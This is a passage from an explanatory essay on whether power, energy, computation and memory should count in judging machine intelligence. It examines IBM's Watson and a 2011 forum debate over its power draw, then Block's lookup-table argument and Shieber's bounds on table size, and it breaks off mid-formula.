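# Whether energy and power limits should count in judging progress toward machine intelligence

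## What is being asked, and the quantities involved

Researchers usually judge progress toward machine intelligence by results, such as whether a program wins a game, passes an examination, or answers questions as well as people do. Machines often need far more electricity, computing time or memory than a person does to get these results, and observers disagree about whether that should count. Suppose two machines give the same answers to the same questions, but one draws a thousand times as much power. Some people would call that machine less intelligent, or at least a smaller step forward. Others would call the two equally intelligent and say that one costs more to run.

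The dispute predates today's chatbots and arose, for instance, over Watson, the IBM computer that beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Part of it is a real disagreement about what intelligence is, but much of it comes from treating power, energy and computation as one quantity, and from people meaning different things when they say efficiency should "count".

### Five quantities

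- Power is the rate at which a system uses energy, in watts (W). One watt is one joule per second.
- Energy is power multiplied by time, in joules or kilowatt-hours (kWh). It is what an answer costs in total.
- Operations are the elementary calculation steps a program performs. In AI the usual count is of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are sums and products of numbers with a fractional part.
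- Runtime is the time a system takes to produce an answer.
- Memory is the storage a system needs in order to run, in bytes.

These quantities can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose a person whose body runs at 150 W takes a working day to do a job, and a machine running at 10 kW does it in five minutes. The machine draws more power but uses less energy.

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
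| Power | 150 W | 10 kW |
| Runtime | 8 hours | 5 minutes |
| Energy | 1.2 kWh | 0.83 kWh |

The machine draws 67 times as much power as the person but uses about 30% less energy because it finishes sooner. If it needed more than 7.2 minutes, it would use more energy than the person.

Researchers who measure efficiency have to choose between power and energy. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text) small enough to run on a personal computer. It reports accuracy per watt (average accuracy divided by average power) and accuracy per joule (average accuracy divided by average energy use, where energy is power times runtime). If the person and the machine in the example both get the job right, the person scores 67 times higher per watt and the machine scores 1.4 times higher per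 joule. In the paper's data, the two measures mostly give the same ranking but differ on the size of the gap. Running the same models, Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip achieved 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of Apple's M4 Max, a personal computer chip, and 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule, because it also finished sooner.

The reversal is sharper among supercomputers. TOP500 (2026), the project that ranks the world's fastest machines, also publishes the Green500, which ranks them by operations per second per watt. KAIROS, a small French machine, ranked first on the June Green500 with 73.3 billion operations per second per watt, but about 445th in speed, with 3.05 quadrillion operations per second. LineShine, the Chinese system that TOP500 lists as the fastest, is roughly 720 times as fast.

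A model can also need a lot of memory while performing a fairly modest number of operations. The model gpt-oss-120b has 120 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, but it uses at most 20 billion of them for each fragment of text it processes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues explain that the parameters in use determine power and runtime, while the total number determines how much storage the computer needs.

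### What the hardware contributes and what the program demands

Power breaks down into two factors:

power = energy per operation × operations per second

Power is energy per operation times operations per second. The hardware mainly determines the energy per operation, while the operations per second are the rate the program needs to answer in the time allowed. Multiplying power by the runtime gives the energy used for an answer, which equals energy per operation times the total number of operations.

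Computing hardware is quickly becoming more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at a peak of 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt, or about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, a program that draws 10 kW now would draw about 350 W in ten years, running the same code and giving the same answers. A judgment that the program was unintelligent because it drew 10 kW could therefore change even though only the hardware had improved.

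Watts are a poor unit for judging a program. Operations and memory are better because they stay roughly fixed when the program moves to a newer machine. Watts are suitable for judging the whole installation, including its chips.

The division is only approximate. An operation on 16-bit numbers uses much less energy than one on 64-bit numbers, which is partly why the H100's figure is so far above that of KAIROS, which has chips of the same generation. Efficiency also depends on how the operator runs the system. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre chip delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule when it handled 64 queries together as when it handled them one at a time.

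Their attempt to divide the credit for recent progress between models and hardware shows how hard the two can be to separate. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, and they attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, with 3.1 again for the models and 5.9 for the hardware. But the 3.1 is the rise in the share of queries answered successfully, from 23.2% to 71.3%, so "model progress" here means more right answers and doesn't include any reduction in operations per answer. The 1.7 matches the fall in average power that their figures imply, from about 290 W to about 170 W, which depends on the models' demands as well as on the chips.

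### Training, inference and where to stop counting

Training is the one-time computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation done each time somebody uses it. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the training of a recent leading model at about 10^26 operations and a single reply at about 10^14. At those figures, inference would match training in total computation after a trillion replies. A billion users sending three messages a day would reach that number in about eleven months.

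The energy attributed to one reply depends on what is counted. At the H100's peak efficiency, 10^14 operations take about 70 joules, or 0.02 watt-hours (Wh). Lavista Ferres, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large, well-run services, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Ostrovsky's figure for a 100-word message to a free chatbot is 0.6 Wh, which includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model. Chips in service run below peak efficiency, and less than half of the power entering an AI data centre reaches them, because cooling and other equipment use the rest. These figures span a thirtyfold range without any disagreement about how the program works.

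The same choice arises on the human side. At a summit in India in February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, responded to a question about electricity by saying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He mentioned twenty years of food and the evolution of the species. He argued that the fair comparison is between the energy a person uses to answer a question and the energy a trained model uses, and that AI has "probably" caught up on that basis.

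Altman is right about consistency, though he has an obvious interest in the answer. At 150 W, a person uses roughly 26,000 kWh in twenty years, some 22,000 times the energy of the working day in the example. A comparison is lopsided if it counts the energy used to train a machine but only the energy a person uses while doing the work. The case for counting evolution is weaker, because it also produced the people who wrote the text that language models learn from, so it belongs on both sides. A model's training energy can also be spread over everyone who uses it, whereas the energy used to raise a person equips only that person.

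Outsiders can rarely do this accounting properly. The software developer Willison (2026) complains that the major AI companies refuse to fully quantify their energy use. Even the report he considers the best available, published by the French company Mistral in July 2025, did not separate training from inference.

### Four readings of "count"

A person who says that resource limits should count may mean any of four things.

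Energy and power limits may be part of the definition of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as "the ability to optimally use limited resources—including time—to achieve goals" (quoted in Yudkowsky, 2008, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*). *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) includes energy in a formal measure of intelligence.

A machine's energy and power use may be evidence about its method. Some critics took Watson's racks of servers as a sign that it was crudely searching a huge store of text and had little grasp of the questions.

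Energy and power limits may be a research target. A laboratory might try to build a question-answering system that runs on about 20 watts, as the brain does, hoping the limit would force it to find better ways of representing knowledge.

Energy and power limits may also be a practical requirement. A model meant for a laptop has to work within the laptop's memory, battery and cooling, however capable it is.

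One can accept one of these and reject another. A laptop manufacturer needs the practical requirement but can ignore the definition. Someone who treats power use as evidence about a program's method will stop relying on it once the code is open to inspection, while someone who includes efficiency in the definition of intelligence will still count it. A researcher may also hold that efficiency is part of intelligence but think a power limit is a bad target for now, because they believe the quickest way to get an efficient program is to build an inefficient one first and then study it.

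Many people who argue about this subject answer one interpretation of the question and mistakenly claim to have answered another. For example, data centres strain the electricity grid, which is a good reason to want models that use less energy but has no bearing on whether current models are intelligent.

### The two positions

The case for counting resources is that, on some problems, success with unlimited resources is very little evidence of a program's quality. If a program can check whether an answer is right, and the possible answers are finite, it can try them one after another until it succeeds. Yudkowsky's example is natural selection, which has produced remarkable designs over 3.85 billion years. He argues that human engineers with the same time and number of trials would do overwhelmingly better, and a measure that ignored resources would miss the difference. He admits that dividing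 results by resources is crude, but he is prepared to defend comparing systems at equal resources and ranking the better performer higher.

The case for counting only results is that a problem is solved however much energy the solution took. More than 150 watts is available, and a researcher who may use it can attempt harder problems than one limited to 150 watts. A forum comment under the heading *Pandemic Prediction Checklist* makes two further points against a writer who stresses efficiency. The first is that if energy is cheap enough, a developer can overcome inefficiency by spending more. The second is that there is no clear reason to judge efficiency by energy, size or operations per second when one could equally measure physical tasks completed per second.

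People on this side add that efficiency tends to come later, and history gives them some support. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite a finding that computing performance per watt doubled every year and a half from 1946 to 2009, which helped move computing from mainframes to personal machines. But this trend only shows that the same task takes less power over time. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* notes that demand for computation has outpaced the 40% yearly gain in hardware efficiency, so the leading systems draw more power each year.

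The power available to a machine is also limited. A machine that drew a billion times the brain's 20 watts would need 20 gigawatts, and Epoch AI put the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. At that scale, the power requirement determines whether anyone can build the machine. This is a strong argument for the practical requirement, but it doesn't change the definition of intelligence, since a machine that needed too much power to be built might still have been intelligent.

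### Brute force and human methods

Defenders of the result-only position often treat two claims as one, though either can be true without the other. The first is that brute force, meaning applying more computation to a simple general method, can succeed. The second is that a successful machine need not work the way people do.

Yudkowsky's remark about flight concerns the second claim. A machine passes the Turing test if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. He compares this to a rule that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which is true but doesn't help anyone design an airplane. Airplanes do not flap their wings, but a well-designed wing is not brute force. A pocket calculator, a closer example, multiplies long numbers by a procedure unlike mental arithmetic and runs on a tiny battery.

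A supercomputer that simulated a human brain cell by cell would follow the human method as closely as a machine can, yet it would draw enormous power. High power use alone therefore does not show that a machine thinks differently from a human.

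## The quiz machine Watson and the demand for a 150-watt rival

IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which three contestants race to press a buzzer for the chance to answer clues on almost any subject. A right answer adds money to a contestant's total and a wrong one subtracts it, so players must judge how sure they are before they buzz. In February 2011 Watson played two games against the show's top two champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

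Watson also made mistakes. One clue in the category "US Cities" described a city whose two largest airports are named after a hero and a battle of the Second World War. The answer was Chicago, but Watson gave Toronto, followed by five question marks to signal low confidence.

David Ferrucci, the computer scientist who led the project, said, "The goal is not to model the human brain." He wanted a computer that was better at understanding ordinary language, "but not necessarily the same way humans do it." Watson therefore did not fail by its builders' own standard just because it was unlike a brain, but it remains an open question how large a step it was toward machine intelligence.

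### How DeepQA chose an answer

Watson ran a program called DeepQA. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), published before the match, describes how it worked.

The program began by analysing the clue. It looked for the word that names the kind of thing wanted, such as "country", and checked whether it should split the clue into parts. It had no internet connection during play. It then searched its stored text, which included encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. The designers made this list long because the program could not recover if the right answer was missing. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates.

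A test that needed little computation then cut the candidates to about 100. For each one, the program added the candidate to the words of the clue, searched again, and collected passages that might support it. More than 50 scoring components rated this evidence. For a clue about who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, the search found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A component that counts shared words gives Ford and Nixon almost the same score, but one that compares the logical structure of the clue and the passage gives Nixon a higher score because he received the pardon. Other components checked dates and places. For a clue about who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the program could rule out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and keep Cervantes.

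Finally, the program merged candidates that were different names for the same thing, ranked them, and estimated the probability that the top one was right. It had learned from past questions with known answers how much weight to give each score. It buzzed if the estimate passed a threshold. The Computing Community Consortium reports that this threshold rose when Watson was ahead and fell when it was behind, so that it took more risks to catch up.

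Watson could take an answer directly from a database for fewer than 2% of clues. Ferrucci and colleagues also tested two simpler systems, one using text search and the other database search. Text search produced answers to more clues but gave little indication of when it was right, while database search gave better confidence estimates, but only for the few clues it could interpret. IBM's earlier question-answering system, developed by four people over six years, got only 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right after four weeks of adaptation.

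### Two hours or three seconds

Dow's *A Hardware & Software Overview* (2011) lists Watson's hardware as 90 IBM Power 750 servers with 2,880 processor cores and 16 terabytes (TB) of memory. Together they could perform about 80 trillion floating-point operations per second (80 teraflops). The text Watson searched took up only about 1 TB, and IBM kept it in memory because disks were too slow. IBM's *Watson* puts the memory at 15 TB and explains that the system held copies of parts of the data on different groups of servers.

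Watson needed most of this hardware for speed. Ferrucci and colleagues report that early versions ran on a single processor and took two hours to answer a question. Spreading the work over 2,500 cores cut this to between three and five seconds. Two hours divided evenly among 2,500 cores is 2.9 seconds, so the cluster did roughly the same amount of work per question as the single processor.

Watson was already fairly accurate at the end of 2008, when it still took two hours to answer a question. In a large test, it attempted 70% of the clues and got about 70% of those right. By 2010, it got about 85% right while attempting the same share. The team had improved the algorithms in the meantime, and running them on a cluster of computers made them fast enough for television.

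### The sum in "Watts, son"

In 2011 a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, writing as p4wnc6, published a post called "Watts, son". It praised Watson as engineering but argued that the machine's enormous demands for power and memory made its victory less impressive. The post started from the heat that the servers give off. IBM's figures were in British thermal units (BTU) per hour, and one BTU per hour is about 0.293 W:

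90 servers × 6,649 BTU per hour ≈ 598,000 BTU per hour ≈ 175 kW

The post took 150 W as a generous estimate for a person standing still. On these figures, Watson drew about 1,170 times as much power as one opponent. The energy ratio is the same because both had the same few seconds to answer. In three seconds, Watson would use about 146 watt-hours (Wh) at 175 kW, and the person would use 0.125 Wh at 150 W.

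The calculation is correct, but it uses each server's maximum power. IBM's *Models 8233-E8B and 8236-E8C server specifications* lists nearly the same limit per server, 6,655 BTU per hour or 1,950 W, and notes that actual power varies greatly with the configuration. Other published figures differ. KQED's *IBM's Watson Computer and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, reporting on a talk by Ferrucci, gives about 80 kW, with 20 tons of cooling capacity. Malik (2018), in *AI needs power, lots of it*, cites a 200 kW estimate by Kaushik Roy of Purdue University.

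The cooling figure best fits the lowest of the three power figures. A ton of cooling removes 12,000 BTU of heat per hour, so 20 tons would remove about 70 kW. That is roughly right for a machine drawing 80 kW, whereas one drawing 175 kW would need about 50 tons. Watson's ratio to a 150 W person could therefore be nearer 530 than 1,170. Either ratio supports the post's complaint, but a much higher estimate was circulating at the time. The Dish's *Humans Beat Watson… On Energy Use?* (2011) quotes the writer Jonah Lehrer, who put the brain at 12 W. He could find no reliable figure for Watson but guessed that it used many tens of thousands of times as much energy as all the brains on stage combined. Even at 200 kW, Watson would have drawn only about 8,300 times as much as two such brains.

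Watson looks quite different when measured by operations or memory. Computerwoche's *Brain behind IBM's Watson not unlike a human's* reports a comparison by IBM's Tony Pearson, who used Ray Kurzweil's estimates for the brain.

| | Watson | Person | Watson as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 175 kW (maximum) | 150 W (whole body) | 1,170 |
| Operations per second | 80 trillion | 100 trillion (Kurzweil's estimate for the brain) | 0.8 |
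| Memory | 1 TB (data in use) | 1.25 TB (Kurzweil's estimate for the brain) | 0.8 |

Pearson concluded that Watson was "80% human". This comparison is rough at best, because nobody can confidently count a brain's operations or measure its storage. But if the estimates are anywhere near right, Watson's excess power use came mainly from the energy its hardware needed for each operation.

### What the post asked for

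The post proposed a harder contest, to build a machine like Watson, or like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, that draws no more power than an average person and has comparable memory and speed. It argued that nobody could do this without finding a way to represent and reason about knowledge roughly as efficiently as people do. These limits would rule out collecting a huge number of measurements for each example and fitting a statistical model to them. The post called for publicity and research money to go toward this goal, and it acknowledged that Watson might be a first step, to be followed by an effort to shrink it.

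Much of the difficulty of meeting a 150 W limit comes from the requirement for speed. At Watson's maximum power, 150 W is enough to run about two and a half of its 2,880 cores. One core would need two hours to answer a clue, so these would need about 49 minutes. Their share of the memory would be only about 14 gigabytes, far less than the 1 TB of text, so reading from disks would slow them further. Still, the program could in principle stay within 150 W if it had no time limit. Requiring an answer in three seconds turns the power limit into an energy limit of about 450 joules per clue.

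### The same program on better hardware

A commenter asked what would happen if a program passed the Turing test on power-hungry hardware and somebody then moved it to hardware with the same specifications that used less energy. By p4wnc6's standard, the program would go from failure to success without any change in what it did.

p4wnc6 replied that this ignores the physical limits of computing. Nobody can do the same computation for vastly less power, so a machine that has to run on little power needs a better program. The commenter answered that this assumes computers had already reached those limits. If they had, power would be just another way of counting operations per second. If they hadn't, power would be a worse measure than operations per second.

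Later hardware has shown that the commenter was right on the factual part of this exchange. At 175 kW, Watson's servers could do about 0.46 billion operations per second per watt. KAIROS, the French computer at the top of the June 2026 efficiency ranking, does 73.3 billion, about 160 times as many. At that efficiency, Watson's 80 trillion operations per second would take about 1.1 kW, only seven times the power of a person. Watson probably wouldn't gain the full 160-fold improvement, since it mostly processed text and KAIROS was ranked on arithmetic. If Watson really drew 80 kW, the improvement is about 70-fold, which is still far more than p4wnc6 allowed for in reply.

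The reply has another weakness, because p4wnc6 also said the brain performs around a thousand trillion operations per second. On that estimate, Watson matched the champions with less than a tenth of the brain's operations. Another commenter, who thought the gap was even larger, said this made the program more impressive. p4wnc6 objected that operations in a brain and operations in a computer are too different to compare. That may well be true, but it also removes the grounds for saying Watson's program was less efficient than a person's way of thinking.

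### The computer wired to heaters

Another commenter sharpened the point with a thought experiment about two rooms. A program that can pass the Turing test competes in each.

- In room A, the program runs on an ordinary home computer. Its rival is a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain, running on supercomputers that draw about ten megawatts.
- In room B, the program runs on the same home computer parts, but someone has connected them to heating elements and a cooling system that together draw about ten megawatts. Its rival is the person whose brain the supercomputers simulated, using that brain.

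If power decides the contest, the program wins in room A and the person wins in room B. The commenter thought this made no sense, since the same program faces the same mind in both rooms.

p4wnc6 agreed that heaters which play no part in the computation are irrelevant, but said that no real computer is like that. Watson's heat came from its computing. This is a fair defence of the complaint about Watson, but it gives up power as the measure. To leave out the heaters, a judge has to look past the total and ask what the electricity is doing, which means looking at the computation.

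The reply also addresses only half of the example. The supercomputers in room A have no idle heaters, and all their power goes into the simulation or keeping it running. They also perform far more operations than the home computer. Yet if the simulation is accurate, it gives the same answers as the person in room B. Someone who makes efficiency part of the definition of intelligence must therefore call the simulation less intelligent than the person it copies, even if they measure efficiency in operations rather than watts.

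That position is consistent, but it uses "intelligent" to mean something other than the quality of a mind's answers. Because p4wnc6 gave no independent reason to use the word that way, the post's case for counting watts as part of the definition fails.

### What Watson's power said about its method

In the thread, p4wnc6 also used Watson's hardware as evidence of how it worked. On this argument, a machine that needs huge resources to answer questions is more likely to be crudely searching a store of ready-made knowledge than one that gives the same answers on a small computer. The inference is reasonable, and p4wnc6 sensibly limited it to observers who know nothing about the software.

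The observer could know a good deal about Watson, because the article by Ferrucci and colleagues had been available since 2010. The method it describes was only partly what one would guess from the hardware. Watson depended on searching a large store of text and combined many scores in a statistical model, much as p4wnc6 suspected, but some of those scores came from analysing grammar, dates and geography. The charge that such a model merely fits its training examples is also wrong, because the team measured Watson's accuracy on more than 2,000 questions that it had kept separate for testing.

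Early tests contradict one supporter of the post, who wrote that Watson was a very large and costly version of something researchers already knew how to do very well. IBM's existing system and an open-source rival developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University both scored below 15% on *Jeopardy!* clues after little adaptation. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge that more investment would have improved both systems, but IBM spent many months trying to adapt existing methods before replacing nearly its whole approach.

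The size of the cluster was also poor evidence because it mainly reflected the three-second deadline. Dow pointed out that most organisations do not need answers in three seconds and could use smaller configurations. The same program on a tenth of the servers would have drawn a tenth of the power and taken about ten times as long.

### Was inflexibility the real fault?

One commenter was also unimpressed by Watson, but because it was inflexible rather than because of its power use. This commenter said a true artificial intelligence would be impressive even if it took every computer on the planet to run, since brute force could solve chess but could not produce intelligence.

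p4wnc6 disputed the last claim, arguing that with unlimited resources even a stored table of replies could pass for intelligent. But this is an answer to the remark about brute force and leaves the complaint about inflexibility untouched. A Watson that ran on 150 W would have had the same gaps in its abilities.

IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that Watson could not handle, which were those that used pictures or sound and those that needed spoken instructions. A person can play one such game after the host explains in a single sentence that each word consists of two postal abbreviations for American states and that the contestant has to name the states. "Vain," for example, gives Virginia and Indiana.

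Within factual question answering, Watson's software, DeepQA, was more adaptable than the complaint suggests. Ferrucci and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment with questions from TREC, a standard evaluation for such systems. DeepQA answered about 35% of them correctly without adaptation. After engineers spent a few weeks adding components built for TREC and retraining the part that ranks answers, it scored above 60%. The systems designed for TREC scored below 50%, though much of DeepQA's flexibility came from the engineers' work.

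Ferrucci did not claim that Watson understood language as well as people do. Society for Science's *Watson a game-changer for science* quotes him as saying that people manage with a brain "powered by a tuna-fish sandwich and a glass of water." He was conceding that Watson was less able than people and used more energy. The difference in ability is the stronger criticism of Watson as a step toward general intelligence, and one can show it by asking Watson different kinds of questions. Even p4wnc6 took up a test for exposing the machine that has nothing to do with power. The test, which came from another commenter, is to ask for the machine's second- or third-best answer.

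### Prototype first, optimise later

Several commenters defended waste as a normal stage of engineering. Programmers usually get something working before they make it efficient. One described writing wasteful code in unfamiliar areas to learn enough to write elegant code later. On this view, reducing Watson's power consumption would be worthwhile only if Watson was itself a useful product, and otherwise researchers would make faster progress by being wasteful.

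p4wnc6, who worked in computer vision, accepted this as ordinary practice but denied that Watson was that kind of prototype. Suppose an employer asks for a program to sort ten billion numbers, and the programmer writes one that swaps numbers at random and might finish in ten years. Refining this program will not produce a good one, because the idea behind it is wrong. p4wnc6 thought the same of Watson and claimed that no amount of optimisation could, even in principle, bring it near the efficiency of a primate brain. Someone would have to represent the whole problem of language differently.

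IBM's experience supports the commenters' view of how to get started. According to an account from inside the project published by NASA (2013), more than two years into the work, after a lot of progress on the algorithms, Watson still took about two hours to answer a question, and the team sped it up afterwards. To find out what worked, Ferrucci and colleagues ran more than 5,500 experiments averaging about 2,000 processor-hours each, or 11 million processor-hours in all. They doubt that they would even have thought of many of these experiments without such hardware.

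This contradicts the post less directly than it seems to, because a 150 W limit on the finished machine would have let IBM use as much computing as it liked during development. IBM's later work made Watson faster but not much more energy-efficient, since the cluster did about as much work per question as the single processor had. Watson is therefore a good example of building a system first and speeding it up later, but a weak one of reducing its energy use later.

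In the longer term, both sides were partly right. Lavista Ferres estimates that a query to a large language-model service uses a median of 0.31 Wh, hundreds of times less than the 146 Wh per clue implied by Watson's maximum power. These services can answer the same sort of clue, and they use trained neural networks, which represent language very differently from DeepQA. That fits p4wnc6's belief that large savings would require a new representation. But companies trained these models with far more computing than Watson ever used, so the savings don't support the belief that a strict power limit was the way to find such a representation.

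### When more than 150 watts is available

The last objection concerns what researchers should work on. One commenter argued that a 150 W limit would keep researchers from harder problems they could work on with the power available. Another said that researchers should not insist on a small, cheap version of human-level reasoning before anyone had built a large one, and that smaller versions would follow once people understood the problem.

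p4wnc6 answered that problems with tight limits are often more useful to solve, and that the insights carry over to other problems. A machine that needs less power is also easier to live with, since anyone sharing a room with Watson would soon feel its heat. This last point is a sound practical requirement, and nobody in the thread denied it.

p4wnc6 supported the claim about insights with an example from face recognition. A researcher in a hurry can train 10,000 classifiers over a month and keep the best 2,000, producing a system that works but explains nothing. Researchers who had spent years studying how monkeys recognise faces did badly at first, p4wnc6 said, but were now beating the commercial systems. Even if those researchers did succeed by studying the brain, the example doesn't show that a limit on power led them to do so.

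Watson's own development offers a better test, because the project had one strict limit: a few seconds for each answer. That limit led the team to add the quick filter that discards weak candidates before the slower scoring, but most of the speedup came from adding servers. As long as IBM could buy more hardware, a time limit alone could not force it to find a more efficient method. A power limit as well would have ruled out adding so many servers, which is the best argument for the post's proposal.

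Under a 150-watt limit, Watson's builders might have found a better way to represent knowledge, but they might also have designed a more efficient chip or settled for a smaller store of text and more wrong answers. A laboratory interested in representation would do better to limit the operations and memory allowed per answer, since a more efficient chip would not help it meet those limits. With that change, the post's demand is a reasonable research target, alongside harder problems that need all the power researchers can get.

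## A table that stores every reply

Philosophers had discussed a stored table of replies for decades before p4wnc6 brought it up in the argument over Watson. It interested them because it seems to combine perfect behaviour with no intelligence. It is also the extreme case of brute force, since the machine has a stored answer for every situation and works nothing out.

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gave the standard version. His target was the view that intelligence is simply a capacity to behave intelligently, which the Turing test seems to assume. He first set aside the test's human judges, who are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code, mostly by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock response, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.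 Block therefore considered a stricter definition, on which a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks whatever. He then described a machine that meets this definition for an hour:

1. The programmers consider everything that two parties could type to each other in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous.
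2. They record every conversation in which the second party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they imitate one particular person, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.
3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence of that conversation.
4. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

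Because the machine looks up the whole conversation so far, its replies can refer to earlier remarks and show irritation when the judge repeats a question. Block nevertheless concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber traces the idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who sketched it in 1956.

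### Why many people deny that the table thinks

Block's first reason is that the programmers did all the thinking. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it and put it in the table. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so his opponents have thought of every brilliant move he makes.

A commenter in the Watson thread made the same point about ordinary Turing tests, where nobody credits the keyboard with the intelligence of the person typing on it. The commenter allowed that the table and its creator might together form an intelligent system, but did not accept that the table alone could be one.

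Block still accepts that a designed machine could be intelligent if it has its own ways of learning and solving problems, just as people are intelligent even though they owe much to their parents. He also doesn't require a machine to think as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like humans but process information very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

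The programmers' contribution also can't be the whole explanation. Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had arisen by cosmic accident, without programmers. He thinks its processing lacks "richness", which he admits he cannot define precisely.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Its behaviour does differ from a person's in one way, because the table runs out after an hour. Block answers that people also stop eventually, and that programmers could in principle extend the table to cover a human lifetime.

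### An expensive machine with cheap replies

Block describes a version of the table arranged as a tree, with a branch for each remark the judge might make and one stored reply on each branch. To answer, the machine only has to follow the branch that matches the latest remark, so each reply takes very few operations. Shieber observes that the size of the machine explodes, not the time its search takes.

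Someone who judged efficiency by operations per answer would therefore rate the table as more efficient than a person. A full count of the resources it uses has to include the memory and the work of filling it. The same problem arises with training and inference, since a developer can reduce the computation needed for each use by doing a great deal of computation beforehand.

Filling the table might require a mind. Block allows that the programmers could work out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological theory of her. If they did so by running a detailed simulation of her for every possible conversation, each reply would result from rich processing, but that processing would have happened before the test began.

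### Counting the conversations

Block knew that the table would be too large to build. He took an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's test needs 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version is smaller because the programmers store only one reply to each sentence the judge might type, so only the judge's fifty sentences multiply, but it still has 10^750 branches.

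A simple formula gives the longest input that a table can handle. Each input needs its own entry, and each entry takes up at least one bit. There are 2^n possible inputs containing n bits of information, so a table with S bits of storage can cover at most

n = log₂ S

bits of input. Written English carries only about one bit per character, because its letters and words are so predictable. There are far more than 2^n strings of n letters, but only about 2^n of them are plausible English.

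Suppose the table could use all the storage in the universe. Physicists working on gravity have found that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, and Shieber puts the resulting limit for the universe at about 10^120 bits. Then n is about 400 bits (120 × 3.32). At one bit per character, the table could cover about 400 characters of English, or 80 words of five characters each. Block's more cautious count of sentences gives a similar limit of eight sentences, which can form 10^120 possible series.

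Shieber's own main calculation allows more storage. He assumed that every region of space about 10^-35 metres across could hold one bit, because quantum theory suggests that storing anything at a smaller scale would take enough energy to form a black hole. This assumption gave 10^184 bits for the whole universe, which he rounded up to 10^200. He concluded that a table could handle about 670 characters, or 140 words, and would fail in less than a minute at a normal speaking rate of 200 words a minute.

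The table below applies the formula to several amounts of storage. It includes a lower estimate for the universe by the physicist Seth Lloyd, which Shieber also cites.

| Storage available | Bits | Characters of input | Words | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's expected machine | 10^9 | 30 | 6 | 2 seconds |
| Universe, Lloyd's estimate | 10^90 | 299 | 60 | 18 seconds |
| Universe, surface-area limit | 10^120 | 399 | 80 | 24 seconds |
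| Universe, Shieber's generous figure | 10^200 | 664 | 133 | 40 seconds |
| A thousand orders of magnitude more | 10^1200 | 3,986 | 797 | 4 minutes |

The first row comes from Turing's prediction that machines would play his imitation game well by the end of the twentieth century. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), he was assuming a storage capacity of 10^9. A reply table of that size could handle questions of only about six words, so Turing could not have been expecting machines to use one.

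The result hardly depends on the physics, because doubling the storage adds only one more character. Shieber rounded his estimate up by sixteen orders of magnitude, which added about 53 characters.

*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) also accounts for the time signals need to travel. A table that filled the universe would be useless in conversation, since most of its entries would be billions of light years away. With light-speed communication, the longest test the table could pass falls from 37 to 27 seconds, or to 18 seconds if the storage limit depends on surface area. At a more realistic density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a machine one mile in radius could last less than six seconds. Shieber's 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, puts the limit at a few seconds, "which is no Turing Test at all."

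### How a short conversation can rule out a table

The table must cover every question the judge might ask, but the judge asks only a few. A machine that happened to store replies to only those questions would need very little memory. So the size of the full table matters only if the judge can infer from a few good answers that the machine could have answered other questions too.

Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. In such a proof, one party questions another until the questioner is convinced of a claim, with a small and calculable chance of error. His analogy is a dartboard painted partly red. If someone throws many darts at random and three quarters land on red, then red probably covers at least half the board.

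Suppose a judge picks k lines of questioning at random and the machine replies sensibly in three quarters of them. Shieber shows that the probability of this happening, if the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning, is below

e^(−k/16)

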